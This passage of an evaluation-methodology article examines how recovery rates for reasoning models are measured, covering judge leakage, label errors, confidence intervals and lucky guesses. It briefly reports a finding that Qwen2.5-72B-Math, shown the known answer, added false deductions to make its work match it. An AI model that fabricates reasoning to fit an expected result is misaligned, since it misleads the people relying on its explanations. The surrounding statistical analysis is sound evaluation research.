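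Another label, confidence calibration, has a pattern that leakage would explain. GPT-4o was supposed to apply this label when a model's expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. It applied the label to 84.7% of the text traces with right answers and 0.6% of those with wrong ones. But a trace with a wrong answer can be well calibrated, for instance when the model gives a weak argument and admits that it is unsure. The model acknowledged uncertainty in 30.8% of the wrong-answer traces (nearly 1,000), yet GPT-4o marked only about 20 of all the wrong-answer traces as calibrated.

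There are also innocent explanations. The models were small and may have been overconfident in most of their errors, and one expression of doubt doesn't make a whole trace well calibrated. Nyandwi and colleagues also point out that the mark depends on more than a correct answer, since GPT-4o gave it to 95.9% of sound text traces but only 3.4% of lucky guesses, which also have correct answers. The point is fair but limited, because GPT-4o decided which traces were lucky guesses in the same response, with the same answer in view, so a general impression of the trace could have produced both marks.

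Their better evidence comes from simple classifiers they trained on the internal states of two Qwen3-4B models. The classifiers predicted the calibration mark better than chance among right-answer traces alone, so the mark reflects something about those traces besides the outcome. The same test was not possible on wrong-answer traces because too few had the mark.

Showing the judge the answer also has benefits. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether a model that cannot tell if an answer is correct can reliably assess the reasoning behind it. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this with a full reference solution, which gives more information than the answer alone. GPT-4o's success rate at finding the first wrong step rose from 54.5% to 63.6% on grade school problems and from 39.3% to 43.7%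 on harder ones.

Another of their models, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, did worse when it was shown the solution, falling from 45.0% to 30.4% on the grade school problems. When the researchers asked it to correct a student's work, it often left the original mistake in place and added false deductions later, apparently to make the ending match the known answer.

Ling and colleagues ran each of their four models on three groups of errors, with and without the correct answer. In 11 of the 12 comparisons the difference was not statistically significant, and in the twelfth it was negligible. This suggests that hiding the correct answer from a judge need not reduce its accuracy much.

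Neither experiment shows how much leakage affects a recovery rate. Srivatsa and colleagues used only solutions with wrong answers. Ling and colleagues pooled their results within each group of errors, so a judge that became more lenient towards traces with right answers and harsher towards those with wrong answers could have shown no overall change. A direct test would label the same traces with and without the answer, then compare the labels separately for traces with right and wrong answers.

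### What label errors do to the rate

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, of which 700 are sound and correct and 300 are flawed. If 30 of the flawed traces end in the right answer, the true recovery rate is 30/300, or 10%. The table shows what different judges would report.

| What the judge gets wrong | Flagged traces with right answers | All flagged traces | Measured recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
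| Nothing | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| Flags 5% of the sound traces | 65 | 335 | 19.4% |
| Misses half the flawed traces with right answers | 15 | 285 | 5.3% |
| Makes both mistakes | 50 | 320 | 15.6% |
| Misses half of all flawed traces | 15 | 150 | 10% |

A 5% false alarm rate almost doubles the recovery rate because there are 700 sound traces that could be wrongly flagged and only 30 real recoveries. In the last row, the judge misses flaws equally often in right-answer and wrong-answer traces, which leaves the recovery rate unchanged even if it misses many. If leakage made the judge overlook flaws in right-answer traces, it would lower the recovery rate, as in the third row, whereas false alarms raise it.

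A 5% false alarm rate is optimistic for GPT-4o, which wrongly flagged 23.4% of the sound MATH solutions in *ProcessBench*. At that rate, it would flag 164 of the 700 sound traces here. Even if it also caught every real flaw, the measured recovery rate would be 194/464, or 42%.

GPT-4o can't have raised false alarms that often on MATH-500 in the Nyandwi study. Thinking models got 81.4% of answers right overall. They were right in 40.8% of the traces GPT-4o flagged as containing a failure and, going by the range reported for all benchmarks, in 96% to 99% of the rest. These figures imply that GPT-4o flagged only about 13% to 15% of the traces with right answers. But if it wrongly flagged just 5% of the right-answer traces whose reasoning was sound, about a third of the apparent recoveries would be false.

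The error rate may also differ between the models being compared. If the false alarm rate were the same for thinking and instruct models, it would inflate both recovery rates on MATH-500 but would not create the gap between them. A higher rate on long traces, which contain more text to object to, could create part of that gap. Length might also have the opposite effect and make a judge more lenient. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, judges comparing two answers were biased towards the one with harmless padding. This bias fell from 0.547 for the weakest judge to about 0.13 for the strongest.

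### A procedure for labelling

Most of these problems are measurable, and the following procedure would measure them at moderate cost.

1. Leave the correct answer out of the judge's prompt. The judge then can't mark lucky guesses, so it should mark whether the reasoning supports the stated conclusion, and a program can combine that mark with the answer check afterwards. Hiding the answer won't blind a judge that can solve the problem itself, as almost any current model could with the baker's rolls. On problems too hard for the judge, it may cost some accuracy. Labelling a few hundred traces both ways, and comparing the results by outcome, would show how much the answer matters.

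2. Label every trace twice, using models from different developers, and report kappa for each failure mode separately. If kappa is low, rewrite the definition or drop the label. Because models can share mistakes, agreement between them doesn't replace a human check.

3. Have people read a random sample of the flagged traces with right answers, without seeing the judge's marks. In the example with a 5% false alarm rate, they would find that 35 of the 65 apparent recoveries were sound all along. A sample of 100 from a larger set would estimate that share to within about ten points. A random sample of all traces contains too few of these cases. By the same arithmetic as for MATH-500, about 8% of the text traces in the Nyandwi study were flagged and correct, so the 120 that people checked probably included about ten. Nyandwi and colleagues have released their annotations, so other researchers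 could draw a proper sample from them.

4. Have people read unflagged traces with right answers too, since these are the only place to find missed flaws in this group. This takes more reading. If the judge misses half the flawed traces with right answers, 15 flawed traces lie hidden among 715 unflagged ones, and a sample of 100 would turn up about two.

5. Report the error rates for each failure mode and each type of model, then use them to correct the recovery rate. If a judge flags *k* of *N* right-answer traces, wrongly flags a share *a* of the sound ones and misses a share *m* of the flawed ones, the number that are really flawed is about (*k* − *aN*) / (1 − *a* − *m*). With 65 flags on 730 right-answer traces, *a* = 0.05 and *m* = 0, this gives 28.5/0.95, or 30, which is the true number. The flagged wrong-answer traces need a similar correction if the judge misses flaws there. When *aN*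 is close to *k*, a small error in *a* changes the result a great deal, so the corrected rate should come with a range.

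## Calculating the recovery rate

Nyandwi and colleagues define the Recovery Rate of a model *m* as a conditional probability:

Recovery(*m*) = P(correct | at least one failure marked)

Traces without a marked failure don't enter the calculation, and a lucky guess counts as a recovery like any other.

### The study's design

The 15 models have 3 to 9 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The eight text-only models each answered about 350 questions from each of LogiQA2, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro (14 subject areas). The seven vision-language models each answered 350 questions from VisualPuzzles, 300 from MathVista (mathematics with figures) and 350 from MMMU (specialist knowledge with images). In the main dataset, each model answered each question once.

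The comparison between thinking and instruct models is imperfect. Only five pairs share both a family and a size, and only two of those are text models. The instruct group for text also includes Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2-Base, a base model, meaning a text predictor that has not yet had instruction training. It may recover less often for reasons unrelated to long traces. Nyandwi and colleagues report that analyses restricted to the matched pairs are consistent with their overall results.

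### How accuracy, failure and recovery fit together

Every trace either has a marked failure or has none, so a model's right answers come from two places. Let *x* be the share of traces with a marked failure, *R* the recovery rate, and *S* the accuracy of traces without a marked failure. Overall accuracy *A* is then

*A* = *xR* + (1 − *x*)*S*

and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*S* − *A*) / (*S* − *R*).

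This is useful because the study's main results list accuracy, the recovery rate and the rate of each failure mode, but not the share of traces with at least one failure. Adding up the rates of the seven modes would overstate that share, since many traces are marked with several modes. For a group of models, the equation is exact if the recovery rate is calculated from all the group's traces pooled together, and approximate if it is an average of separate rates.

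On MATH-500, *A* was 81.4% and *R* 40.8% for thinking models, against 74.3% and 17.8% for instruct models. With *S* at 98%, within the reported range of 96% to 99%,

- thinking models: *x* = (98 − 81.4) / (98 − 40.8) = 29.0%
- instruct models: *x* = (98 − 74.3) / (98 − 17.8) = 29.6%

The lower end of the range for *S*, 96%, can't be right. It would make *x* 26.4% for thinking models and 27.7% for instruct models, but GPT-4o marked logical failures alone in 28.6% and 29.1% of their traces. At 99%, *x* would be 30.2% and 30.4%. So both kinds of model wrote flawed traces about 29% to 30% of the time.

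These limits also mean that nearly every flawed trace on MATH-500 had a logical failure. The other six modes added at most a point or two to *x*. Even post-hoc rationalization, one of the vaguest modes, almost always appeared alongside a logical failure.

Once *x* is known, the traces can be sorted into four cells by whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning is sound. The table shows the result per 100 traces, with *S* at 98%.

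| MATH-500, per 100 traces | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| No marked failure, right answer | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| No marked failure, wrong answer | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Marked failure, right answer | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Marked failure, wrong answer | 17.2 | 24.3 |

The two groups produced almost the same number of right answers with clean traces. Nearly all of the thinking models' advantage comes from right answers whose reasoning GPT-4o judged flawed.

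The equation can also be used to check the study's counts. Applied to all six benchmarks, with *S* between 96% and 99%, it implies about 8,100 to 8,400 flawed traces. That fits the tables, in which GPT-4o marked a logical failure in 3,229 text traces and 3,914 image traces, or 7,143 altogether. It doesn't fit a chart in the same paper that breaks recovery down by behaviour. According to its caption, the chart covers traces with at least one detected failure, but it includes only 4,778. Since logical failures alone account for 7,143 traces, the chart must rest on a subset. The chart is the basis for the finding that flawed traces with self-correction ended correctly 39 percentage points more often than those without it. If the subset isn't random, that difference may not hold for the remaining flawed traces.

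### Splitting the accuracy gap on MATH-500

A model can raise its accuracy by failing less often or by recovering more often. If *S* is the same for both groups, the accuracy gap between thinking models (*T*) and instruct models (*I*) splits exactly into those two parts:

*A*(T) − *A*(I) = *x̄* × (*R*(T) − *R*(I)) + (*x*(I) − *x*(T)) × (*S* − *R̄*)

The bars denote averages of the two groups. The first product is the part from better recovery, and the second is the part from fewer failures. On MATH-500, with *S* at 98%:

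- better recovery: 0.293 × 23.0 = 6.7 points
- fewer failures: 0.0053 × 68.7 = 0.4 points

Together they make up the gap of 7.1 points. We use averages because the split would otherwise depend slightly on which group serves as the baseline, though here that choice would shift the recovery part by only about 0.1 points. The exact value of *S* also matters little. The recovery part would be between 6.6 and 7.0 points even if the two groups had different values of *S* within the possible range.

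Nyandwi and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that recovery is "a mechanism behind thinking-model gains". The arithmetic can't establish that much, because a recovery gap was bound to appear once the two failure rates came out equal. If *S* were exactly 1, every wrong answer would come from a flawed trace, and the equation would reduce to

*R* = 1 − (1 − *A*) / *x*.

Two models with the same *x* and different accuracy must then have different recovery rates. The study found that GPT-4o marked failures equally often in the two groups, although one group gave fewer wrong answers. Better recovery would produce that pattern, but so would a tendency for GPT-4o to mark more failures in long traces that end correctly.

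Equal failure rates also don't mean equally serious failures. Suppose an instruct model writes 100 traces, of which 30 contain a serious error, and it recovers in 5 of those 30. A thinking model also writes 100 traces. Only 22 contain a serious error, and it recovers in 4 of them, almost the same proportion. But its traces are longer, and 8 more contain a slip that doesn't affect the answer. If all the clean traces end correctly, the results are as follows.

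| | Instruct model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a marked failure | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, right answers | 5 | 12 |
| Recovery rate | 17% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 82% |
| Recovery rate for serious errors only | 17% | 18% |

These invented figures are close to the real ones for MATH-500. Under the formula, the whole accuracy gap would count as better recovery, but the thinking model makes fewer serious errors and is hardly any better at repairing them. The split therefore describes where the extra correct answers appear in the table of marks. Showing what long traces cause would require an experiment.

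### How uncertain a recovery rate is

An accuracy figure rests on all of a model's traces, while a recovery rate rests only on the flawed ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard statistics for model evaluations, treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. Under that assumption, the standard error of a proportion depends on the number of cases behind it. For a recovery rate the number is *n*, the count of flawed traces:

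SE = √(*R*(1 − *R*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it.

In a separate test on MATH-500, the thinking version of Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 92.3% and a recovery rate of 60.9%. With 350 traces and *S* at 98%, the equation for *x* gives about 54 flawed traces. The interval for the recovery rate is therefore plus or minus 13 points (48% to 74%), compared with plus or minus 2.8 points for accuracy. Stronger models produce fewer flawed traces, so their recovery rates are less precise.

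With very few flawed traces the formula breaks down. If a model recovers from all ten of its failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the true rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals of this type on simulated benchmark results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

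[*R* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ten recoveries out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. For 33 out of 54, roughly the case of Qwen3-14B, it runs from 48% to 73%, so at that size the choice of formula hardly matters.

The difference between two recovery rates is even less certain. Nyandwi and colleagues prompted the thinking version of Qwen3-4B to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant area of knowledge and notice when information was missing. On 500 MATH-500 questions, its accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.6%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 2.6 to 9.0 points. Its recovery rate rose from 57.1% to 68.9%, but they give no interval for that gain. The equation implies about 161 flawed traces without the prompt and 127 with it. If these are treated as independent samples, the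 11.8-point gain in recovery has a 95% interval of about 1 to 23 points.

Miller also gives a formula for how many cases an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose one model recovers from 40% of its failures and another from 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an unpaired comparison needs about 385 flawed traces from each model. If 30% of traces are flawed, the evaluator needs nearly 1,300 traces per model, but MATH-500 has only 500 problems. With 350 traces per model, the smallest difference the evaluator could detect with the same probability is about 19 points.

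### Traces that share a question

All these calculations assume that the traces are independent. When four models answer the same 350 questions, their traces are not independent, because if one model fails to repair its reasoning on a question, another is likely to fail too. Treating the pooled traces as independent will therefore produce an interval that is too narrow.

Miller measured this effect for accuracy. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. On MGSM, which has 250 grade school problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. MGSM is the closer parallel because it also has several attempts at the same underlying problem.

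For a recovery rate, the most direct solution is to resample by question:

1. Group all the traces by question, so that each question keeps every trace from both sets of models.
2. Draw 350 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Count the flawed traces among them and the right answers among those, then calculate both recovery rates and the difference.
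4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Resampling also accounts for chance variation in the number of flawed traces, because each draw produces a different number. It keeps the comparison paired, since both groups always face the same questions. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average but makes an exception for complicated estimators and sampling schemes, which can reasonably include a ratio over grouped traces. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles evaluation data that are paired by question and grouped by repeated sampling.

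Resampling is less dependable when few questions have flawed traces. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, resampled intervals were too narrow for small samples. For grouped questions, the only method that worked at every sample size was a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. When one model answers each question once, the Wilson interval is enough because every flawed trace belongs to a different question.

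The MATH-500 gap remains clear after these corrections. The thinking models had about 406 flawed traces and the instruct models about 414. If all the traces were independent, the 23-point difference in recovery would have an interval of plus or minus 6 points. In the worst case, the four traces on each question would always succeed or fail together, which would double the interval to plus or minus 12 points and still leave zero well outside it. These intervals cover only uncertainty about the questions. With only four models in each group, it's much less clear how well the difference would generalize to other thinking and instruct models.

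### Failing on different questions

Even a precise recovery rate can mislead, because each model is assessed only on its own failures. A strong model may fail only on hard questions, where recovery is unlikely, while a weak model also fails on easy ones, where it has a good chance of recovering. Here is an invented example with 100 easy and 100 hard questions.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
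| Flawed traces on easy questions | 40 | 5 |
| Recovered | 20 (50%) | 3 (60%) |
| Flawed traces on hard questions | 80 | 60 |
| Recovered | 8 (10%) | 9 (15%) |
| Overall recovery rate | 28 of 120 (23%) | 12 of 65 (18%) |

The strong model recovers more often on both easy and hard questions, but its overall rate is lower because almost all of its failures are on hard questions, compared with two-thirds of the weak model's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

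Thinking and instruct models had similar failure rates on MATH-500, so a distortion of this size is less likely there. But the failures may have fallen on different questions. The recovery gap understates the thinking models' advantage if they failed mainly on the hardest problems, and overstates it if GPT-4o marked many slips in their long traces on easy problems.

Selection can also make a treatment look as if it improves recovery when it actually prevents failures. In the prompting experiment, the model without the prompt had about 161 flawed traces, of which 92 ended correctly and 69 did not. With the prompt, it had about 127, of which 88 ended correctly and 39 did not. The recovery rate rose, even though the number of recoveries fell slightly, because there were 30 fewer flawed traces with wrong answers. The prompt may have helped the model repair those errors or stopped it from making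 them. If the prompt had prevented 34 of the 69 unrecovered failures and changed nothing else, the recovery rate would have risen to 92 out of 127, or 72%, more than the 68.9% observed.

Sampling several traces for each question and comparing the models within questions controls for differences in difficulty. Nyandwi and colleagues used a similar method to study behaviours. They generated eight traces per question from two Qwen3-4B models on 250 MATH-500 problems, then compared traces of the same question with and without a given behaviour. Self-correction was associated with a 27-point advantage in the thinking model and an 8-point advantage in the instruct model. They did not make a within-question comparison for the Recovery Rate.

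To compare two models, an evaluator would keep the questions on which both had at least one flawed trace, calculate each model's recovery rate on each question, and average the differences, weighting every question equally. In the invented example, giving easy and hard questions equal weight would produce rates of 37.5% for the strong model and 30% for the weak model, which ranks them correctly. The confidence interval should come from resampling questions, because eight traces of the same question are not independent.

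The number of samples per question limits which questions can be compared. If a model writes a flawed trace on a given question 30% of the time, eight traces will include at least one flawed trace in 94% of cases. If it does so 10% of the time, they will include one in only 57% of cases, and the chance that two such models both have one is about a third. The comparison therefore favors questions that both models find difficult, and it can't estimate recovery on questions where one of them almost never writes a flawed trace. More samples per question reduce this problem, but they can't replace more questions. In an example by Miller with evenly spread difficulty, going from one answer per question to two cut the variance of an accuracy estimate by a third, and no number of extra answers could cut it by more than two-thirds.

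Comparing models on the same question controls for the difficulty of the problem but not the severity of the error. One model may drop a minus sign while another misunderstands the problem, and the dropped sign is much easier to repair. To compare recovery from the same error, an experimenter has to insert that error into each model's reasoning.

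## Telling a repaired error from a lucky guess

Every trace labelled a lucky guess counts as a recovery, because the label requires both flawed reasoning and a right answer. A model that guesses well therefore gets the same credit as one that corrects its mistake.

### How many recoveries were lucky guesses

Nyandwi and colleagues report how often GPT-4o labeled a trace a lucky guess, but not how many recoveries received that label. The figures below are estimates from their published tables and the accuracy equation. On MATH-500, about 11.8 of every 100 thinking traces and 5.3 of every 100 instruct traces were recoveries. GPT-4o labeled 7.9 and 3.6 of every 100 traces, respectively, as lucky guesses. If all the traces with that label reached the right answer, lucky guesses make up about two-thirds of the recoveries in both groups.

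An adjusted recovery rate removes the lucky guesses from the numerator. It keeps them in the denominator, because these traces were flawed and the judge did not credit the reasoning with the answer. If *L* is the share of all traces labelled lucky guesses, the adjusted rate is

(*xR* − *L*) / *x* = *R* − *L* / *x*

On MATH-500, with *S* at 98%:

- thinking models: 40.8 − 7.9 / 0.290 = 13.6%
- instruct models: 17.8 − 3.6 / 0.296 = 5.6%

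Across the possible values of *S*, the adjusted rate is 13% to 15% for thinking models and 5% to 6% for instruct models. Thinking models still recover more than twice as often, but the gap shrinks from 23 points to about 8. An evaluator who doesn't want to count lucky guesses as failures can also drop them from the denominator, which gives 19% for thinking models and 6% for instruct models.

The same estimate is possible for every benchmark.

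| Per 100 traces | Thinking: recoveries | Thinking: lucky guesses | Instruct: recoveries | Instruct: lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 18.9 | 15.1 (80%) | 6.4 | 5.1 (80%) |
| MathVista | 18.1 | 11.9 (66%) | 29.5 | 27.0 (91%) |
| MMMU | 19.6 | 11.5 (59%) | 24.0 | 18.3 (76%) |
| LogiQA2 | 5.6 | 4.4 (78%) | 13.2 | 11.8 (89%) |
| MATH-500 | 11.8 | 7.9 (67%) | 5.3 | 3.6 (68%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 9.6 | 6.6 (68%) | 3.2 | 2.7 (85%) |

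The percentages are the shares of recoveries that are lucky guesses. They range from 58% to 94% when *S* is between 96% and 99%, so lucky guesses are the majority in all twelve cases.

These estimates assume that GPT-4o followed the definition and never called a wrong answer a lucky guess. They also assume that the recovery rates and the lucky-guess rates are averaged over traces in the same way. If one pools all the traces and the other averages the models' separate rates, the shares will be somewhat off. The estimates pass a weak test, since lucky guesses never outnumber recoveries. The released annotations would allow an exact count of the recoveries marked as lucky guesses.

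To exclude lucky guesses from the recovery rate, an evaluator has to remove the traces themselves. Deleting only the lucky-guess label from the list of failure modes would leave most lucky guesses in the count, because nearly every flawed trace on MATH-500 also has a logical-failure mark. At most, deleting the label would lower the recovery rate from 40.8% to about 37% for thinking models, and from 17.8% to about 14% for instruct models.

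### What the label covers besides luck

The adjusted rate may exclude too many correct answers. MATH-500 problems require open-ended answers, so a blind guess is almost never right. Thinking models answered incorrectly in 18.6% of their traces, and GPT-4o labeled another 7.9% as lucky. Even if every wrong answer was a failed guess, the models would have to have guessed correctly 30% of the time. Chance therefore can't explain most of the answers labeled lucky.

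This can happen because the definition requires only that the written reasoning be wrong or irrelevant, and a model may have worked out the answer without writing the steps, or remembered it from training. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) includes a close reading of traces for problems that require counting through cases. Of 80 correct answers to problems beyond what the models could normally handle, 30 came without a completed enumeration. Some providers show only a paraphrase of the model's trace, so part of the missing work may have been in the original.

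GPT-4o also marked self-correction in 46.2% of the text traces it labeled lucky guesses, compared with 24.0% of the sound ones. The mark requires the model being judged to explicitly revise an earlier statement. The rate was probably higher among thinking models, since they produced only about half of these lucky guesses and instruct models seldom correct themselves. In image traces, the rates were nearly equal, at 37.6% for lucky guesses and 37.8% for sound traces.

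A revision can replace one wrong step with another, so these marks don't prove that the models repaired anything. But if the 46.2% also applied to thinking models on MATH-500, and every one of those revisions fixed the error, 26% of the flawed traces would have ended in a repair, about twice the adjusted rate of 13.6%. The adjusted rate and the published rate of 40.8% are best read as the ends of a range that contains the true rate of repair, if GPT-4o's other marks are right.

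### What chance would give

A blind guess among *k* options is right one time in *k*, which gives a baseline for multiple-choice benchmarks. In their standard versions, VisualPuzzles and LogiQA2 have four options per question, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten. MMMU is mostly multiple choice, and MathVista mixes multiple-choice and open questions. The baseline for those two therefore depends on which questions the model failed.

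| | Blind guess | Recovery, thinking | Recovery, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 25% | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| LogiQA2 | 25% | 11.1% | 24.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% or slightly more | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MMMU | Varies by question | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| MathVista | Varies by question | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | Close to zero | 40.8% | 17.8% |

Thinking models on VisualPuzzles and instruct models on LogiQA2 recover at almost exactly the rate that guessing would produce. Each group has the higher recovery rate on its benchmark, so its advantage there could consist of guesses. Chance can't explain the MATH-500 rates. To tell whether it could explain the rates on MMMU and MathVista, an evaluator would need the number of options for each failed question.

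However, when models repair none of their errors, flawed traces can score below chance, because test writers often choose wrong options that match common mistakes. In the baker's problem, a model that carries 74 forward will always choose the wrong option, 54.

The judge can also push the recovery rate below chance. Suppose a model guesses blindly on 100 four-option questions and gets 25 right. A judge that is given the correct answers marks a failure in all 75 traces with wrong answers, but excuses the reasoning in 15 of the 25 traces with right ones. The recovery rate is then 10 out of 85, or 12%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

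Flawed traces can also score above chance without any repair. A model that correctly rules out two of four options and then guesses between the other two will be right half the time.

A simple equation shows why one recovery rate can't separate guesses from repairs. Suppose a share *g* of the flawed traces end in a blind guess, a share *r* end in a repair, and the rest carry the error through to a wrong answer. Then

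*R* = *r* + *g* / *k*

With four options per question, a recovery rate of 25% could come from a model that always guesses (*g* = 1, *r* = 0) or from one that never guesses and repairs a quarter of its errors (*g* = 0, *r* = 0.25). Using ten options would tell them apart, because the first model's rate would fall to 10% and the second's would stay at 25%. A fall to 19% would give *g* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.15. This assumes that the extra options don't change how often the model guesses or repairs.

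### Following errors through a trace

To classify a single trace, an evaluator needs to know whether the answer depends on the error. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this by mapping which steps in a trace draw on which earlier ones. It uses 1,260 traces from five models. Three are thinking models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two are not (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct). The models answered 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond and 24 debate questions. The error analysis covers only the mathematics and science traces.

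Their method has four stages:

1. A language model divides the trace into steps of at most one sentence and labels each one's role, such as planning, inference or conclusion.
2. For each step, a language model lists the earlier steps it depends on and names the relation. For example, a step may follow from an earlier one, or contradict it.
3. A language model judges whether each inference is correct, given the steps up to two links back.
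4. The links show where each error leads. Lee and colleagues call an error unused if it does not lead to a final answer, neglected if it supports a correct answer, and faithful if it leads to a wrong one.

In the baker's traces, the model sometimes counts tray by tray and doesn't use the wrong product, and sometimes leaves it uncorrected but makes a second mistake that cancels the first.

For the three thinking models, Lee and colleagues report that 79.6% of errors went unused in the final answer, 6.0% contributed to a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These figures appear to give six combinations of model and benchmark equal weight, although 7,735 of the 8,134 errors came from GPQA. Weighting every error equally gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. By the same count, the two other models' 1,126 errors were much more likely to be used in an answer. Only 44% went unused, while 13% contributed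 to a correct answer and 42% led to a wrong one.

A model can leave an error unused without repairing it. When the researchers read 30 unused errors from thinking models, they found that the model had switched to another strategy in 12 cases and explicitly corrected the error in 10. In three more, it had rejected the assumption behind the error. Two errors were irrelevant facts, and in the last three cases the automatic annotation had missed a link.

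The traces also show that a correction doesn't prove there was an error. The judge considered 64% of the steps that models corrected to be right already. 84% of the replacements were right. A phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" can therefore introduce a needless or even harmful change.

The link percentages count errors rather than traces, so they can't be compared directly with a Recovery Rate. When people checked 153 of the flagged errors, they confirmed 94, found 29 partly wrong and rejected 30. False alarms matter most for the 6.0% that fed a correct answer, because if the judge wrongly flags a sound step in a sound solution, that step would fall into this group.

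Lee and colleagues also repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces using a different model, GPT-5.1, to draw the links. The share of errors that went unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that fed into a correct answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share that led to a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused seems reliable, but how the remaining errors are divided depends heavily on which model draws the links.

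GPQA is multiple choice and AIME is not, so the difference between the two benchmarks fits the idea that answer options help flawed traces succeed. The table shows how many of the errors that reached an answer supported a correct one.

| | AIME, open answers | GPQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 39% |
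| QwQ-32B | 48% | 35% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the limited choice of answers, because a model can write down the wrong molecule and still pick the right option. QwQ-32B does not fit the pattern, and the AIME percentages are based on only 20 to 55 errors per model. The benchmarks also differ in subject, so a cleaner test would use the same questions with and without answer options.

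### Sorting recovered traces

An evaluator with a set of flawed traces that reach right answers can combine these checks by reading each trace first, then running experiments on the cases that remain unclear.

1. **Find the error.** Confirm that the failure is real and that it comes before the model settles on its answer. Discard it if carrying it forward would not have changed the result.

2. **See whether later steps use it.** Links between steps help with long traces, and a person can follow a short one directly. It also helps to ask whether the answer can be derived from the written steps at all. Failing this test is weak evidence of luck, because it is common even when the answer is wrong. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning in 434 of 697 traces with wrong answers.

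3. **Look for a correction.** Note whether the model names the error, states the right value without comment, or drops the approach. The correction has to concern the error from step 1, as long traces often contain several revisions.

4. **Run the question again.** Rerunning it from the beginning shows whether the model can usually solve the problem, but most of the new traces may not contain the error. For a test of recovery, cut the original trace just after the error and let the model continue from there 20 times. With four options, blind guessing would give about five right answers, and ten or more in only 1.4% of cases.

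5. **Change the options.** Shuffle them to see whether the model follows the content or the position, then remove them if the question allows it. A guess will seldom survive removal, while a repair usually should.

Removing the options takes some care, because a question such as "Which of these is largest?" makes no sense without them. For *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) converted 166 multiple-choice mathematics questions from Portuguese national exams into open ones. Two native speakers checked that each question still had a single answer and made sense without its options. Removing the options can also make some problems harder for a legitimate reason, since testing each option against the conditions is a valid way to solve them.

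Step 4 can also start from other points in the trace. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how a model's likelihood of reaching the right answer changes as its trace grows. It treats a late spike as a sign of a lucky guess, since the earlier reasoning had done little to raise that likelihood. A correction near the end could also cause a late spike, so the evaluator still has to read what the model wrote at that point.

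Here is what the experiments would probably show for the baker's problem.

| After "6 × 12 = 74", the model | Does the written answer rest on 74? | 20 continuations from the error | The same without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the error and corrects it | No | Mostly 52 | Mostly 52 |
| Writes "72 − 20 = 52" without comment | No | Mostly 52 | Mostly 52 |
| Starts again, tray by tray | No | 52 when it takes this route, otherwise often 54 | Much the same |
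| Misreads 20 as 22 | Yes | Mostly 54 | Mostly 54 |
| Writes 22 to fit an answer it already has | Yes | Mostly 52 | Mostly 52 |
| Picks 52 as the likeliest option | No | 52 about five times | Rarely 52 |

A reader can't tell the two traces with 22 apart by reading them, but can by comparing their continuations. A misreading that happens to cancel the first error should seldom recur, whereas a model that has already worked out 52 will keep returning to it. This difference helps predict what the model will do next time, but it doesn't mean the written subtraction accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

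The evaluator can then report each category as a share of all flawed traces. Explicit corrections and silent replacements are the clearest repairs, and abandoned approaches should be reported separately. Generating twenty continuations for each of 100 recovered traces takes 2,000 short runs, a modest number for models of the size that Nyandwi and colleagues tested.

### Metrics that require sound reasoning

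Some evaluators avoid the problem of separating repaired errors from lucky guesses by giving credit only when the answer and the reasoning are both right. The best-known such metric is CoT-Pass@K, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It modifies Pass@K, which estimates the chance that at least one of *K* attempts at a question is right.

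Pass@K is especially vulnerable to luck because one right answer among *K* attempts is enough. Sixteen blind guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 99% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so one blind guess has only a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 guesses, the largest *K* that Wen and colleagues tested, would include the right answer 64% of the time.

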